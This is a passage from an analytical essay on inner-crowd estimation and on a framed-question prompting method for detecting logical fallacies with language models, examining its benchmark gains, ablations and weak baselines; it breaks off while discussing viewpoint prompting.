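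Results are similar when people take another person's viewpoint. In *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2020), people made their second estimate as someone they often disagree with, and averaging the two estimates helped more. In a follow-up described in Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, answering as a friend one usually agrees with did no better than a plain second guess. Changing roles was therefore not enough, and the disagreement seems to have mattered. But the disagreeing viewpoint did much worse when the true answer was close to 0% or 100%, and researchers have disputed in later analyses how general the benefit is.

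### Asking a second person

Averaging a person's first estimate with someone else's usually reduces error more than averaging it with their own second estimate. When Herzog and Hertwig averaged each student's first estimate with another student's, error fell by 7.1%, compared with 4.1% when they used the student's own dialectical estimate, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Gomilsek and colleagues found that another person's estimate gave the better average in about 50% of comparisons and the person's own second estimate did in about 43%, with the rest tied.

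The casino data show why. Van Dolder and van den Assem divide the error in a guess into three parts: an error μ that everyone shares, a personal bias with variance τ², and random noise with variance σ². Averaging endless guesses from one person removes only the noise and leaves a squared error of μ² + τ². Averaging single guesses from *n* people leaves μ² + (τ² + σ²)/n. The two are equal when

n = 1 + σ²/τ².

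In the casino data, personal bias varied about twice as much as noise, so *n* is about 1.5, meaning that unlimited guesses by one person were worth about as much as one guess each from 1.5 people. This estimate excludes learning between guesses, which raised the figure to between 1.6 and 2.1.

The result matches the limit of 1/ρ on correlated votes. Two guesses by the same person share that person's bias, so their errors have a correlation of ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), or about 0.67. The limit 1/ρ is therefore again 1.5.

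### Reasons against one's own answer

The instruction to assume that a first answer is wrong comes from earlier research on bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran one experiment on how people evaluate new evidence about social issues and another on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. Both instructions call for care, but only the first directs people to particular thoughts, so the comparison helps to separate the effect of what people think about from the effect of how hard they try.

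Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, studied how listing reasons affects people's confidence in their answers. They used questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered some questions normally and others after writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Listing reasons reduced average confidence from 72.0% to 69.7%. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, but this change was not statistically significant. Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points.

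The second experiment tested whether supporting or contradicting reasons mattered. People chose an answer, wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each, and then rated their confidence. The calibration score in the table is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Reasons written | People | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration score, without and with reasons |
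|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 66 | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 55 | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Only the improvement in calibration from contradicting reasons was statistically significant. Effort alone is a poor explanation for it, because writing a supporting reason also took effort and barely changed calibration. Koriat and colleagues suggest that people already think of supporting reasons without being asked. The calibration score fell by the same 0.006 in the contradicting group and the group that wrote one reason of each kind, so the experiment is weak evidence that a contradicting reason works better alone. Accuracy in the contradicting group rose only from 63.8% to 65.3%, which could be chance, so the experiment is much better evidence for an effect on confidence than for an effect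 on the answers.

Later results are mixed. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000 that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it. But in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers who listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case predicted their success no more realistically. Gomilsek and colleagues asked people for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges did so only about a third of the time, and the dialectical instructions barely changed this. Counterargument prompts for language models resemble the contradicting condition, but their effect on a model's stated confidence needs separate tests.

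### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

A language model can answer the same question again in a new session with no memory of its first answer. Vul and Pashler had to wait three weeks before asking people again, and even then the first answer was only partly forgotten. But anything the model learned wrongly still affects its answers in every session, just as a casino visitor's personal bias affects each of their answers.

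The dialectical instructions refer to a first answer, so in a fresh session the prompt has to include that answer. The model may then stay close to it, as people did when Gaertig and Simmons asked them whether their guess was too high or too low. The framed questions of Jeong and colleagues don't mention an earlier answer, and are closer to the instruction to think of similar animals than to the instruction to assume a mistake.

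The human experiments also mostly concern numbers, and averaging two wrong numbers can give a nearly right one. Labels can't be averaged, so if a model calls the Annie sentence "ad populum" once and "false causality" once, combining the two answers can't produce "faulty generalization". Two votes can only agree or tie, so voting needs at least three answers to correct an error. The percentage gains from averaging dates therefore can't be used to predict the gain from voting on fallacies.

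Work on numerical estimation is closer to the experiments with people. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) uses "wisdom of crowds decoding", which samples repeated guesses from one model and combines them. This corresponds to Herzog and Hertwig's control group, but with more than two guesses, so it tests averaging rather than a change of framing.

The nearest equivalent of a second person is a different model. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) adapted a human experiment on group discussion to models from three families. The tasks included visual estimation, peer review and sports forecasting. Deliberation helped groups of different models but not groups of copies of one model. The copies exchanged views, so this was not a test of independent resampling, but the result fits the human finding that consulting a second source with different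 errors helps more than consulting the same source again.

Repeating a question may also help less when people are more skilled. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks, then asked them to estimate the number. Without training, averaging a person's own answers helped. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate but gave nearly the same answer each time, and averaging their own answers no longer helped, though averaging across people still did. A similarly consistent model would gain little from plain resampling.

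## The counterargument, explanation and goal method and its benchmark results

Jeong and colleagues use the counterargument, explanation and goal framings to identify the fallacy in a text. The basic version of the method needs no worked examples or extra training.

### The four steps

In the formulas below, *x* is the text, *f* is one of the three framings and M is the language model.

1. The model writes a counterargument to the text, an explanation of it and a statement of its goal, each in a separate call: c_f = M(x, instruction for f). For the Annie sentence, the counterargument might be that plenty of girls never set foot in a Starbucks.
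2. The model turns each of these into a question about the text: q_f = M(x, c_f). The goal, for example, becomes a question about the speaker's attitude towards girls.
3. The model reads the text with one question at a time and returns a fallacy label, y_f. The question's score is the log-probability of that label, summed over its tokens: s_f = Σ log P(token t of y_f | x, q_f, earlier tokens of y_f).
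4. A final prompt contains the text, the three questions and their order by score, and the model returns its answer: y = M(x, q_1, q_2, q_3), where q_1 has the highest score and q_3 the lowest.

The first three steps take three calls each and the last takes one, for a total of ten calls per text. A plain prompt takes one call, so it should get ten samples in a comparison that matches the number of calls.

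The scores for the Annie sentence (0.82 for explanation, 0.64 for goal and 0.50 for counterargument) are presumably plain probabilities, since a log-probability can't be positive. Their logarithms are −0.20, −0.45 and −0.69, which rank the questions in the same order.

The score measures how strongly a question pushes the model towards one label, whether or not that label is right. A leading question such as "Why is this an appeal to popularity?" would make the model almost certain of ad populum and would rank first. The explanation question about Annie may have a milder version of this advantage. It mentions stereotypes, and a stereotype is a generalization about a group, so the question partly gives away the answer. Jeong and colleagues also used reliability diagrams to examine the model's calibration.

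The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 would produce the same ranking as the actual ones, even though the questions would then be nearly tied.

### Where the three framings came from

*Case-Based Reasoning with Language Models for Classification of Logical Fallacies* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) had already used counterarguments, explanations and goals for the same task, to look up similar cases. In one of its examples, a student blames a thunderstorm for unfinished homework. The counterargument mentions other possible causes, such as tiredness, and the goal is to justify not finishing. A fourth kind of information, structure, replaces the content with letters: "There was an X with Y therefore I did not do Z."

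Two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and Codex, wrote this information for each text. The system added one kind of information at a time to the text, converted the combination into a vector, and retrieved the labelled case with the most similar vector. A small language model then classified the new text with the retrieved case alongside it. The table gives F1 scores for three small models on LOGIC, a dataset covering 13 fallacy types. These scores weight each class by its size, so they are not comparable with macro-F1.

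| What the system used to find a similar case | ELECTRA | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No similar case | 0.599 | 0.560 | 0.586 |
| Text alone | 0.635 | 0.619 | 0.596 |
| Text and counterargument | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Text and goal | 0.621 | 0.619 | 0.596 |
| Text and structure | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.611 |
| Text and explanation | 0.578 | 0.559 | 0.532 |

Retrieving a similar case accounted for 0.036 of ELECTRA's improvement, and the counterargument added another 0.022. For RoBERTa, no framing did better than the text alone. Explanations cancelled the whole benefit of retrieval in all three models.

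Jeong and colleagues found the opposite, that explanations were the most useful framing. This may be because they used the explanation differently. An explanation often comes close to naming a fallacy, so it retrieves cases with similar-sounding explanations, and the classifier tends to copy their labels. With explanations, ELECTRA's answer matched the retrieved case's label 44.7% of the time, but that label was right only 27.7% of the time. With counterarguments, the answer matched the retrieved label 22.0% of the time.

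For example, the system had to classify "The house is white; therefore it must be big", which the dataset labels a fallacy of logic. Using the explanations, it retrieved a sentence about people who drive big cars, whose explanation mentions a generalization about a group, and it answered faulty generalization. The method of Jeong and colleagues has no retrieved label to copy, so an explanation that nearly names a fallacy helps whenever that fallacy is the correct one.

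Unlike this earlier work, Jeong and colleagues' method turns each piece of information into a question, ranks the questions by confidence, and does not search for similar cases.

### Results on five datasets

Jeong and colleagues tested GPT and Llama models on five datasets that together cover 29 types of fallacy. ARGOTARIO comes from a game about argumentation, PROPAGANDA from news articles, and LOGIC from teaching materials such as online quizzes. COVID-19 and CLIMATE contain texts on those subjects. The simplest baseline is a zero-shot prompt, which asks for the label without worked examples. Another baseline adds definitions of the fallacies. The table shows macro-F1 for GPT-4.

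| Dataset | Zero-shot prompt | Three ranked questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMATE | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| ARGOTARIO | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| LOGIC | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| PROPAGANDA | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The method helped on all four datasets, but CLIMATE accounts for more than half of the total gain and PROPAGANDA for almost none. The zero-shot score on CLIMATE is only 0.11. GPT-4 was a strong model for its time, so a score this low suggests that the plain prompt failed in some systematic way, perhaps by leading the model to give most texts the same few labels, which would sharply lower macro-F1. A method that only corrected this would show a large gain without any better understanding of the arguments.

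The preprint reports a largest gain of 0.60, while the abstract of the version that Jeong and colleagues published in 2025 reports 0.57. Both numbers appear in the preprint's results for GPT-4 on CLIMATE, where the gain is 0.60 over the zero-shot prompt and 0.57 over the prompt with definitions, which scored 0.14. So the abstract probably reports the same result measured against the prompt with definitions. Adding the definitions raised the score by only 0.03, which suggests that missing definitions were not GPT-4's problem on CLIMATE.

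The COVID-19 results are weak evidence. Every accuracy that Jeong and colleagues report for this dataset is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests a test set of about 14 texts. At that size, one more correct answer raises accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Macro-F1 can change even more, because a single answer can move a class's F1 from 0 to 1 if the class has only one or two test texts, as some may.

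Jeong and colleagues also made a fine-tuned version of the method by training RoBERTa on labelled texts with framed questions attached. RoBERTa, released in 2019, classifies text but doesn't write it, so a larger model has to supply the questions. The published abstract reports gains of up to 0.45 in F1 over earlier fine-tuned models. Ranking can't explain these gains because this version doesn't use it. For the prompted version, finding out whether ranking explains the gains requires an ablation of the ranking, which Jeong and colleagues also ran.

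The gain for RoBERTa is good evidence that the questions contain useful information. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 gains anything from questions it generates itself. A small model given a larger model's questions also benefits from whatever the larger model inferred about the text, but GPT-4 could in principle infer the same things from the text alone.

No single framing suits every fallacy. In the examples given by Sourati and colleagues, the counterargument framing led to the right answer for a false causality, in which a student credits a lucky shirt for a good grade, and the goal framing did for a false dilemma. A counterargument to a causal claim naturally lists other causes, which the fallacious argument leaves out. These individual examples don't show that the pattern holds for whole classes of fallacy.

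The questions can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, and Jeong and colleagues show two cases of this. All three questions go into the final prompt whatever their scores, so a misleading question can affect the answer even if it ranks last. Under a majority vote, the answers to two good questions could outweigh the answer to a misleading one.

### Whether the benchmarks test fallacy detection

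A fallacy detector used on real debates needs to decide whether an argument is fallacious and, if so, name the fallacy. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) argues that the usual benchmarks test only whether a model can name the fallacy.

The paper starts from argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning. One scheme is to support a claim by citing an expert. Each scheme comes with critical questions, such as whether the person cited is an expert in the relevant field. An argument about the climate that cites a named climatologist passes this test, but the same argument citing a talk-show host fails it and counts as a fallacious appeal to authority. A model that flags every appeal to a person's opinion would catch all the fallacies of this type, but it would also wrongly flag the argument that cites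 the climatologist.

A benchmark can expose this mistake only if it contains valid arguments that share a scheme with a fallacy. Two annotators read 183 texts from the "no fallacy" classes of four benchmarks and found only 3 such arguments. None were among the 60 texts sampled from ARGOTARIO, where GPT-4's score rose from 0.50 to 0.83, and 65% of those texts were not arguments at all. The researchers also picked 25 promising candidates by hand, of which the annotators confirmed only 10.

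The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write valid arguments to match known fallacies. Each argument had the same topic and scheme as its matching fallacy, and about the same length and tone, but answered the critical question that the fallacy fails. A different model, DeepSeek, filtered the results. Three people then checked a sample of 72 and judged 67 valid.

The table shows each model's false alarm rate, the share of valid texts it labelled as fallacies. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a small model, on the CoCoLoFa benchmark and only prompted the other three models.

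| Model | False alarms on the benchmark's valid texts | False alarms on matched valid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

A control experiment tested whether the errors arose because machine-written arguments are odd or difficult. The same procedure produced arguments on the same topics but with a different scheme from the original fallacy. ModernBERT gave these the original fallacy's label only 0.4% of the time and the label for their new scheme 85.9% of the time. Odd wording should not cause errors that follow the scheme so closely. The classifier had learned to recognize schemes but not to tell whether an argument uses them properly.

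The false-alarm rates are less reliable because they depend on how the question is framed. The rates in the table come from prompting the models to name the fallacy type. When asked only whether there was a fallacy, all three prompted models gave fewer false alarms on the matched arguments than on the benchmark's own valid texts. The difference was 7.7 percentage points for Sonnet 5, 25.6 for Qwen and 33.2 for Haiku. Singh and colleagues suggest that asking for a type matters because most of the benchmark's valid texts don't fit any of the types offered. They warn that the rates don't predict how often a detector would be wrong in practice.

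Some fallacies are also exceptions. When the researchers wrote matching valid arguments for ARGOTARIO, ModernBERT flagged 78.8% of the valid appeals to authority, compared with 11.7% of the dataset's own valid texts. It flagged only 6.8% of the valid arguments written to match hasty generalizations, the kind of mistake in the Annie sentence. The human checkers and the filter agreed least often on this type, so some of the supposedly valid generalizations may have been flawed.

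Singh and colleagues did not test the method of Jeong and colleagues, but there is reason to expect it to raise more false alarms, because its first prompt states that the text contains a fallacy, even though four of the five datasets include texts without one. Given the valid argument about the climatologist, the model would still explain the supposed fallacy and turn that explanation into a question, and every later step would start from the same assumption. The benchmarks would hardly show these false alarms because they contain so few valid arguments that look like fallacies. The fifth dataset, LOGIC, has no valid texts, so a gain there can come only from better identifying the type of fallacy.

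A separate problem with LOGIC is that some of its classes combine several fallacies, as Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) point out in *Beyond Logical Forms*. Hasty generalization includes slippery slopes, where the speaker predicts an unlikely chain of consequences, and "intentional fallacy" includes moving the goalposts, shifting the burden of proof and "no true Scotsman". A model that correctly recognizes a slippery slope therefore has to label it hasty generalization to be marked correct. A hint that steers the model towards the dataset's labels would improve its score without improving its reasoning.

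### Newer scores

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old. On LOGIC, later models do better with a plain prompt than GPT-4 did with the three ranked questions. In the table, GPT-4's scores come from Jeong and colleagues, and the other models' scores come from Papadopulos and colleagues.

| Model | Prompt | Macro-F1 on LOGIC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 | Three ranked questions | 0.37 |
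| Llama-3.3-70B | Zero-shot | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | Zero-shot | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Patterns for each fallacy | 0.67 |
| o4-mini | Patterns, similar examples and explanations | 0.69 |

The two sets of scores come from different experiments. GPT-4o's zero-shot score of 0.57 is about twice GPT-4's 0.28, which seems too large a difference to come from the newer model alone. The wording of the prompt, the list of labels and the choice of test texts may all have contributed. If a better plain prompt would also have raised GPT-4's score, the gain from the ranked questions is smaller than it looks.

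Prompt wording alone can change a model's score by close to the 0.33 that GPT-4 gained on ARGOTARIO, although the tasks and scores are not the same. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) tested two Llama models on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half of them valid. With optimized prompts, the models reached an F1 of 0.90 to 0.94. When the prompt simply asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.72, where a program that called every argument fallacious would score 0.67. With this simple prompt, the models wrongly flagged 54% to 74% of the valid arguments.

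The patterns in the table also add content to the prompt. Papadopulos and colleagues had one model explain why each training text contains its fallacy and another extract three to six typical patterns per class from the texts and explanations. One pattern for ad populum is that X must be true or good because many people believe or do it. GPT-4o scored 0.67 with the version in which it first picks the closest pattern and then names the fallacy. Extracting the patterns requires labelled texts, so this score is not directly comparable with those for the three questions, which need none.

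The experiment also provides evidence on whether models benefit from material they write themselves. In a variant called multistep, the model first wrote out the logical form of the argument in its own words and then matched it to a pattern. Macro-F1 was lower than with direct matching for five of the six models. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.67 to 0.57, the same as its zero-shot score. Models often wrote a form that did not fit the pattern they then chose. In the method of Jeong and colleagues, the model also writes its own questions, and a poor question can similarly reduce performance.

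Fixed questions avoid this risk. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) broke the definitions of 232 fallacies down into yes-or-no questions and checked the questions by hand. A model works through the questions for each fallacy and returns the first fallacy whose answers all match. Compared with a prompt that contained all 232 descriptions, this method improved results by 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4% for GPT-4o. Each fallacy had only one test text, so if these are percentage points, the gain for GPT-4o is about eight texts.

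Even the best score on LOGIC leaves many errors, but the correct label is often among the model's top few choices. Papadopulos and colleagues asked o4-mini to rank the five patterns that best matched each text. The first pattern belonged to the correct fallacy for 66.7% of the texts, one of the first two did for 75.1%, and one of the five did for 88.5%. In one text, a doctor defends a treatment because it has been standard practice in the department for years. The model's first choice was ad populum and its second was irrelevant authority, which is the dataset's label. Both reasonably describe the mistake, so better reasoning might not settle which one to put first.

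## Ablations: what the ranking and the wording contribute

The benchmark scores alone don't show which parts of the method matter. Jeong and colleagues tested this by keeping the three questions but dropping or shuffling the ranking, by using one question at a time, and by giving the model statements instead of questions.

### With and without the ranking

The table shows GPT-4's macro-F1 when the final prompt contains all three questions, first without a ranking and then with it.

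| Dataset | No ranking | Ranked by confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGOTARIO | 0.80 | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| CLIMATE | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 |
| COVID-19 | 0.85 | 0.76 | −0.09 |

The zero-shot prompt scored 0.50 on ARGOTARIO and 0.11 on CLIMATE. Asking the questions without ranking them raised these scores by 0.30 and 0.48. Ranking added another 0.03 and 0.12, which is 9% of the total gain of 0.33 on ARGOTARIO and 20% of the total gain of 0.60 on CLIMATE. Ranking also uses three of the method's ten calls to score the questions.

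Jeong and colleagues describe the ranked version as consistently better, but the COVID-19 result contradicts this. That test set is probably tiny, so the result isn't good evidence that ranking does harm.

With the questions ranked in random order, GPT-4's score on CLIMATE fell to 0.25, far below the 0.59 it reached with no ranking. GPT-3.5 also scored low with a random order, at 0.31.

The drop in GPT-4's macro-F1 from 0.71 to 0.25 is too large to be explained by a false ranking misleading the model about which question to trust. Three questions have six possible orders, so a random order matches the true one a sixth of the time. If GPT-4 scores 0.71 in those cases, it must average about 0.16 in the others to end up at 0.25. (Macro-F1 doesn't average exactly like this, so the figure is rough.) A wrong order would have to remove nearly everything the questions had contributed. If only the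 first place mattered, a random order would put the right question first a third of the time, and GPT-4 would have to score about 0.02 in the remaining cases, which is even less plausible.

The results for single questions also count against this explanation. With any one of the three questions alone, GPT-3.5 scored at least 0.49 on CLIMATE. If a false ranking had made it rely entirely on the worst question, it should still have scored around 0.49, but it scored 0.31.

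A stated order that conflicts with the content of the questions may confuse the models in a way that a single bad question doesn't. Or the random condition may have differed from the others in more than the order. For example, if the shuffling had attached some questions to the wrong texts, we would expect a score between those of the zero-shot prompt and the full method. There is no evidence that this happened, but running the same questions through all six orders would help to settle whether it did.

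Until someone does that, the random order is a poor baseline for judging the ranking. On CLIMATE, the ranking seems to improve the score by 0.46 over the random order, but it improves it by 0.12 over the unranked questions.

### How many texts the scores rest on

The estimate of about 14 test texts for COVID-19 is inferred from the single-run accuracies, which are all multiples of 1/14. A test set of 28 could also produce these values, but then about half of the accuracies should be odd multiples of 1/28.

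Other descriptions of the dataset make the estimate plausible. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, used a copy of COVID-19 with 154 texts, including some without a fallacy. Alhindi, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition*, put the share without a fallacy at about half. If half of the 154 texts are removed, 77 remain, and the 20% that Jeong and colleagues kept for testing would be about 15.

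A model that gets 12 of 14 texts right has an accuracy of 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 98%. With nine classes, a text that is the only one in its class can change macro-F1 by 0.11, so the ranking's loss of 0.09 on COVID-19 could come from a single text.

The same problem affects CLIMATE, where ranking seemed to help most. Alhindi and colleagues, who created the dataset, had 92 test texts in nine classes, including only 2 hasty generalizations and 5 false analogies. If a model went from missing both hasty generalizations to labelling that class perfectly, macro-F1 would rise by 0.11, almost as much as the 0.12 gain with ranking. Jeong and colleagues split their data in the same proportions, but if their copy of CLIMATE was also smaller, its scores are even noisier.

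Alhindi and colleagues had 174 test texts for ARGOTARIO. With that many texts, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a gain of 0.03 in macro-F1 could easily be chance. None of the three datasets gives firm evidence that the ranking helps.

### One question instead of three

With GPT-3.5, a single question sometimes did better than all three together. On CLIMATE, the explanation question alone scored 0.65 and the combination 0.58. On ARGOTARIO, the goal question alone scored 0.72 and the combination 0.69.

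This fits the case in which one good framing does better alone than combined with two weaker ones. The single question also takes only three model calls, to write the explanation, turn it into a question and label the text, compared with ten for the full method.

But a different framing won on each dataset, and nobody could have known which one to use before seeing the test scores. Picking the best result afterwards also makes that framing look better than it is, because the winner was probably lucky. Suppose the three framings are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 5 points, which is about right for accuracy on 92 texts. The best of the three will then score 4 points too high on average, which would be more than half of the explanation question's lead on CLIMATE. The same calculation for 174 texts gives 3 points, the goal question's whole lead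 on ARGOTARIO.

To make this comparison fair, Jeong and colleagues could have chosen one framing for each dataset using the 15% of their data they had set aside for development, then run it once on the test set. The combination's real advantage may be that it doesn't require this choice. On CLIMATE with GPT-3.5, it scored 0.58, while the worst single framing scored 0.49.

### Turning a statement into a question

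The largest effect in these experiments comes from turning an explanation into a question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.12 when it got the explanation of a CLIMATE text as a statement, and 0.65 when it got a question made from the explanation.

Another result makes it unlikely that models simply respond better to questions than to statements. Jeong and colleagues also made questions from statements like those of Sourati and colleagues, who had used the same framings to look up similar cases. These questions only raised the score from 0.15 to 0.17, and they should have helped more if the grammatical form were responsible.

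Something else must change when the model writes a question from its own explanation. The prompt includes the text again at this step, so the model can add to the explanation as well as rephrase it. It might cut a rambling explanation down to the one point that identifies the fallacy. For the Annie sentence, a paragraph about coffee, gender and advertising might become a question about whether one can assume anything about all girls. The model might also choose one fallacy and build the question around it.

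The statements may also have interfered with the task itself. It is odd that a relevant explanation helped so little, since 0.12 is about what GPT-4 scored with no extra material. After reading a long statement, the model may have continued the discussion or returned a label that was not on the list. Counting the invalid answers in each condition would show whether they account for part of the jump.

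### Hints inside the questions

Some of the example questions that Jeong and colleagues give already name the fallacy. Others come close to naming it, such as the explanation question about Annie, which mentions stereotypes.

If the model that writes the questions sees only the text and the list of possible fallacies, a question that names a fallacy contains the model's own guess rather than a leaked answer. But if the model writes "Does this text make a hasty generalization about girls?", it has already classified the text, and the later steps mostly just need to copy the label. The three framings would then supply three guesses, each made after some written analysis, which is close to ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

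Jeong and colleagues also ran a word-replacement test. This kind of test can show whether a result depends on particular words, but it is less suited to finding hints about the label. For example, a question about "judging everyone by a few cases" hints at hasty generalization without using either word. In a stricter test, someone would guess the label from the questions alone. If the guesses were about as accurate as the full method, the questions would already contain the classification and the final prompt would add little.

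The prompt also states that one of the listed fallacies is present. This encourages false alarms on valid arguments. It can also raise benchmark scores, because a model that relies on this statement won't make the mistake of answering "no fallacy" or naming a fallacy that isn't on the list.

Pan and colleagues tested seven ways of prompting a model to identify fallacies. In one, the model first analysed the text under a neutral instruction, which allowed that it might be reasonable or fallacious, and then named the type of fallacy. On average, 15.1% of the answers named something not on the list or found no fallacy where there was one, compared with 4.1% for a plain prompt that listed the fallacies and their definitions. Part of any gain could therefore come from telling the model that a fallacy is present. The baseline prompt has to tell it the same thing to rule this out.

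Even a mild suggestion has a large effect. The two Llama models wrongly flagged 54% and 74% of valid arguments when Singh asked about a logical fallacy without asserting that there was one, but only 9% and 19% when the prompt offered "valid" and "fallacy" as equal choices.

### A stronger plain prompt

All of these gains are measured against the zero-shot prompt, so they depend on how good that prompt was. Pan and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on several of the same datasets, with one call per text. Their prompt listed the possible fallacies, with or without definitions, and specified the output format. The table compares macro-F1 scores.

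| Dataset | Plain prompt, Jeong and colleagues | Three ranked questions, Jeong and colleagues | Plain prompt, Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGOTARIO | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| LOGIC | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| PROPAGANDA | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

On ARGOTARIO, one call with this prompt did about as well as the three unranked questions, which scored 0.80 and took seven calls. On LOGIC and PROPAGANDA, it did much better than the full method. The test sets were not identical, and for PROPAGANDA, Pan and colleagues also gave the model the surrounding sentences and used fewer fallacy types. Still, the difference on ARGOTARIO is nearly as large as the gain attributed to the three questions.

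The COVID-19 results show how much the choice of texts can matter. The plain prompt of Pan and colleagues scored only 0.20 on this dataset, while Jeong and colleagues report 0.76 and 0.85 with the three questions. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 labelled most of the 154 texts as containing no fallacy. Telling the model that a fallacy was present would have prevented this mistake, so this instruction may explain some of the difference.

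A similar bias could explain the very low zero-shot score on CLIMATE. Pan and colleagues observed that GPT-4 tends to label many kinds of fallacy as hasty generalizations. When they had GPT-4 define the term, its definition included "rushing to a conclusion before you have all relevant facts", which fits almost any bad argument. Only 2 of the 92 test texts in CLIMATE are hasty generalizations, so a model with this bias would get most of the texts wrong. Label names can also cause such a bias. Alhindi and colleagues removed "appeal to" from their label names because the models in their first experiments chose labels with those words too often.

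Extra analysis added little when the plain prompt was already good. Pan and colleagues tried several procedures in which GPT-4 wrote definitions, summarized the text or looked for flaws in it before naming the fallacy. The best procedure for each dataset raised GPT-4's score from 0.789 to 0.799 on ARGOTARIO and from 0.504 to 0.505 on LOGIC. These gains are overstated because Pan and colleagues chose the best procedure after seeing the test scores.

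Pan and colleagues did not test CLIMATE, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain on it came from a weak baseline. The score of 0.71 is itself surprisingly high. Alhindi and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on all five datasets, and it scored 0.20 on CLIMATE. Their two human annotators, who could also read climate scientists' comments on each passage, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.47. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and with these label frequencies 0.47 means they chose the same label about 58% of the time. An expert then decided the final labels. GPT-4 may match the expert better than the annotators matched each other, but the test texts may also have been easier. A replication should publish its test texts and confirm that no information about the correct label reaches the prompts used to generate the questions.

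### Which source of gain the tests support

Averaging can't explain most of the improvement. GPT-3.5 scored 0.65 on CLIMATE with a single explanation question, which gave only one answer per text and so nothing to average. The evidence that better answer selection explains the improvement is also weak, since the ranking selects the answers and its effect was small on one dataset, negative on another and uncertain on all three.

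Extra computation is harder to rule out, but it isn't enough by itself. The explanation given as a statement also took an additional call and more text, but scored only 0.12. The questions made from the other kind of statement presumably took as many calls as the successful ones, and scored 0.17.

The content of the questions is therefore the best-supported source of the gain, though the evidence comes mainly from GPT-3.5 on one small dataset. The useful content may be little more than an early guess at the label. On ARGOTARIO and LOGIC, a better plain prompt without framed questions seems able to provide most or all of the benefit.

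None of the baselines used ten plain samples, which would have matched the full method's number of calls. On CLIMATE, ten samples would probably not have closed the gap. Voting converges on the label the model gives most often for each text, and GPT-4's score of 0.11 suggests that this label was usually wrong. On LOGIC, where the gain was only 0.09, ten samples might have been enough to match the full method. The most informative baseline would use a prompt as good as that of Pan and colleagues, tell the model that a fallacy is present, and have it reason before each of its ten answers.

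## Different framings compared with the same number of plain samples

Nobody has compared the fallacy method with ten plain samples, but researchers have run similar comparisons with equal computation on other tasks, mostly in mathematics. Comparisons in early papers on viewpoint methods only partly matched the amount of computation.

### Viewpoint methods from 2024

*DiPT* (Just, Dabas and colleagues, 2024) prompts GPT-4 Turbo to consider several perspectives within a single response. For a multiple-choice question, the model must explain whether each option could be right. For an open question, it must list possible methods, solve the problem with each and then give a final answer. One example asks for the sum of all whole numbers from −27 up to but not including 27. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the model answered 0. With the DiPT prompt, it tried three methods. One gave −27.5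 because the model miscounted the numbers, but the other two gave the correct answer, −27, which the model chose. The model often settles on the answer that most of its methods produced, which amounts to a vote within one response.

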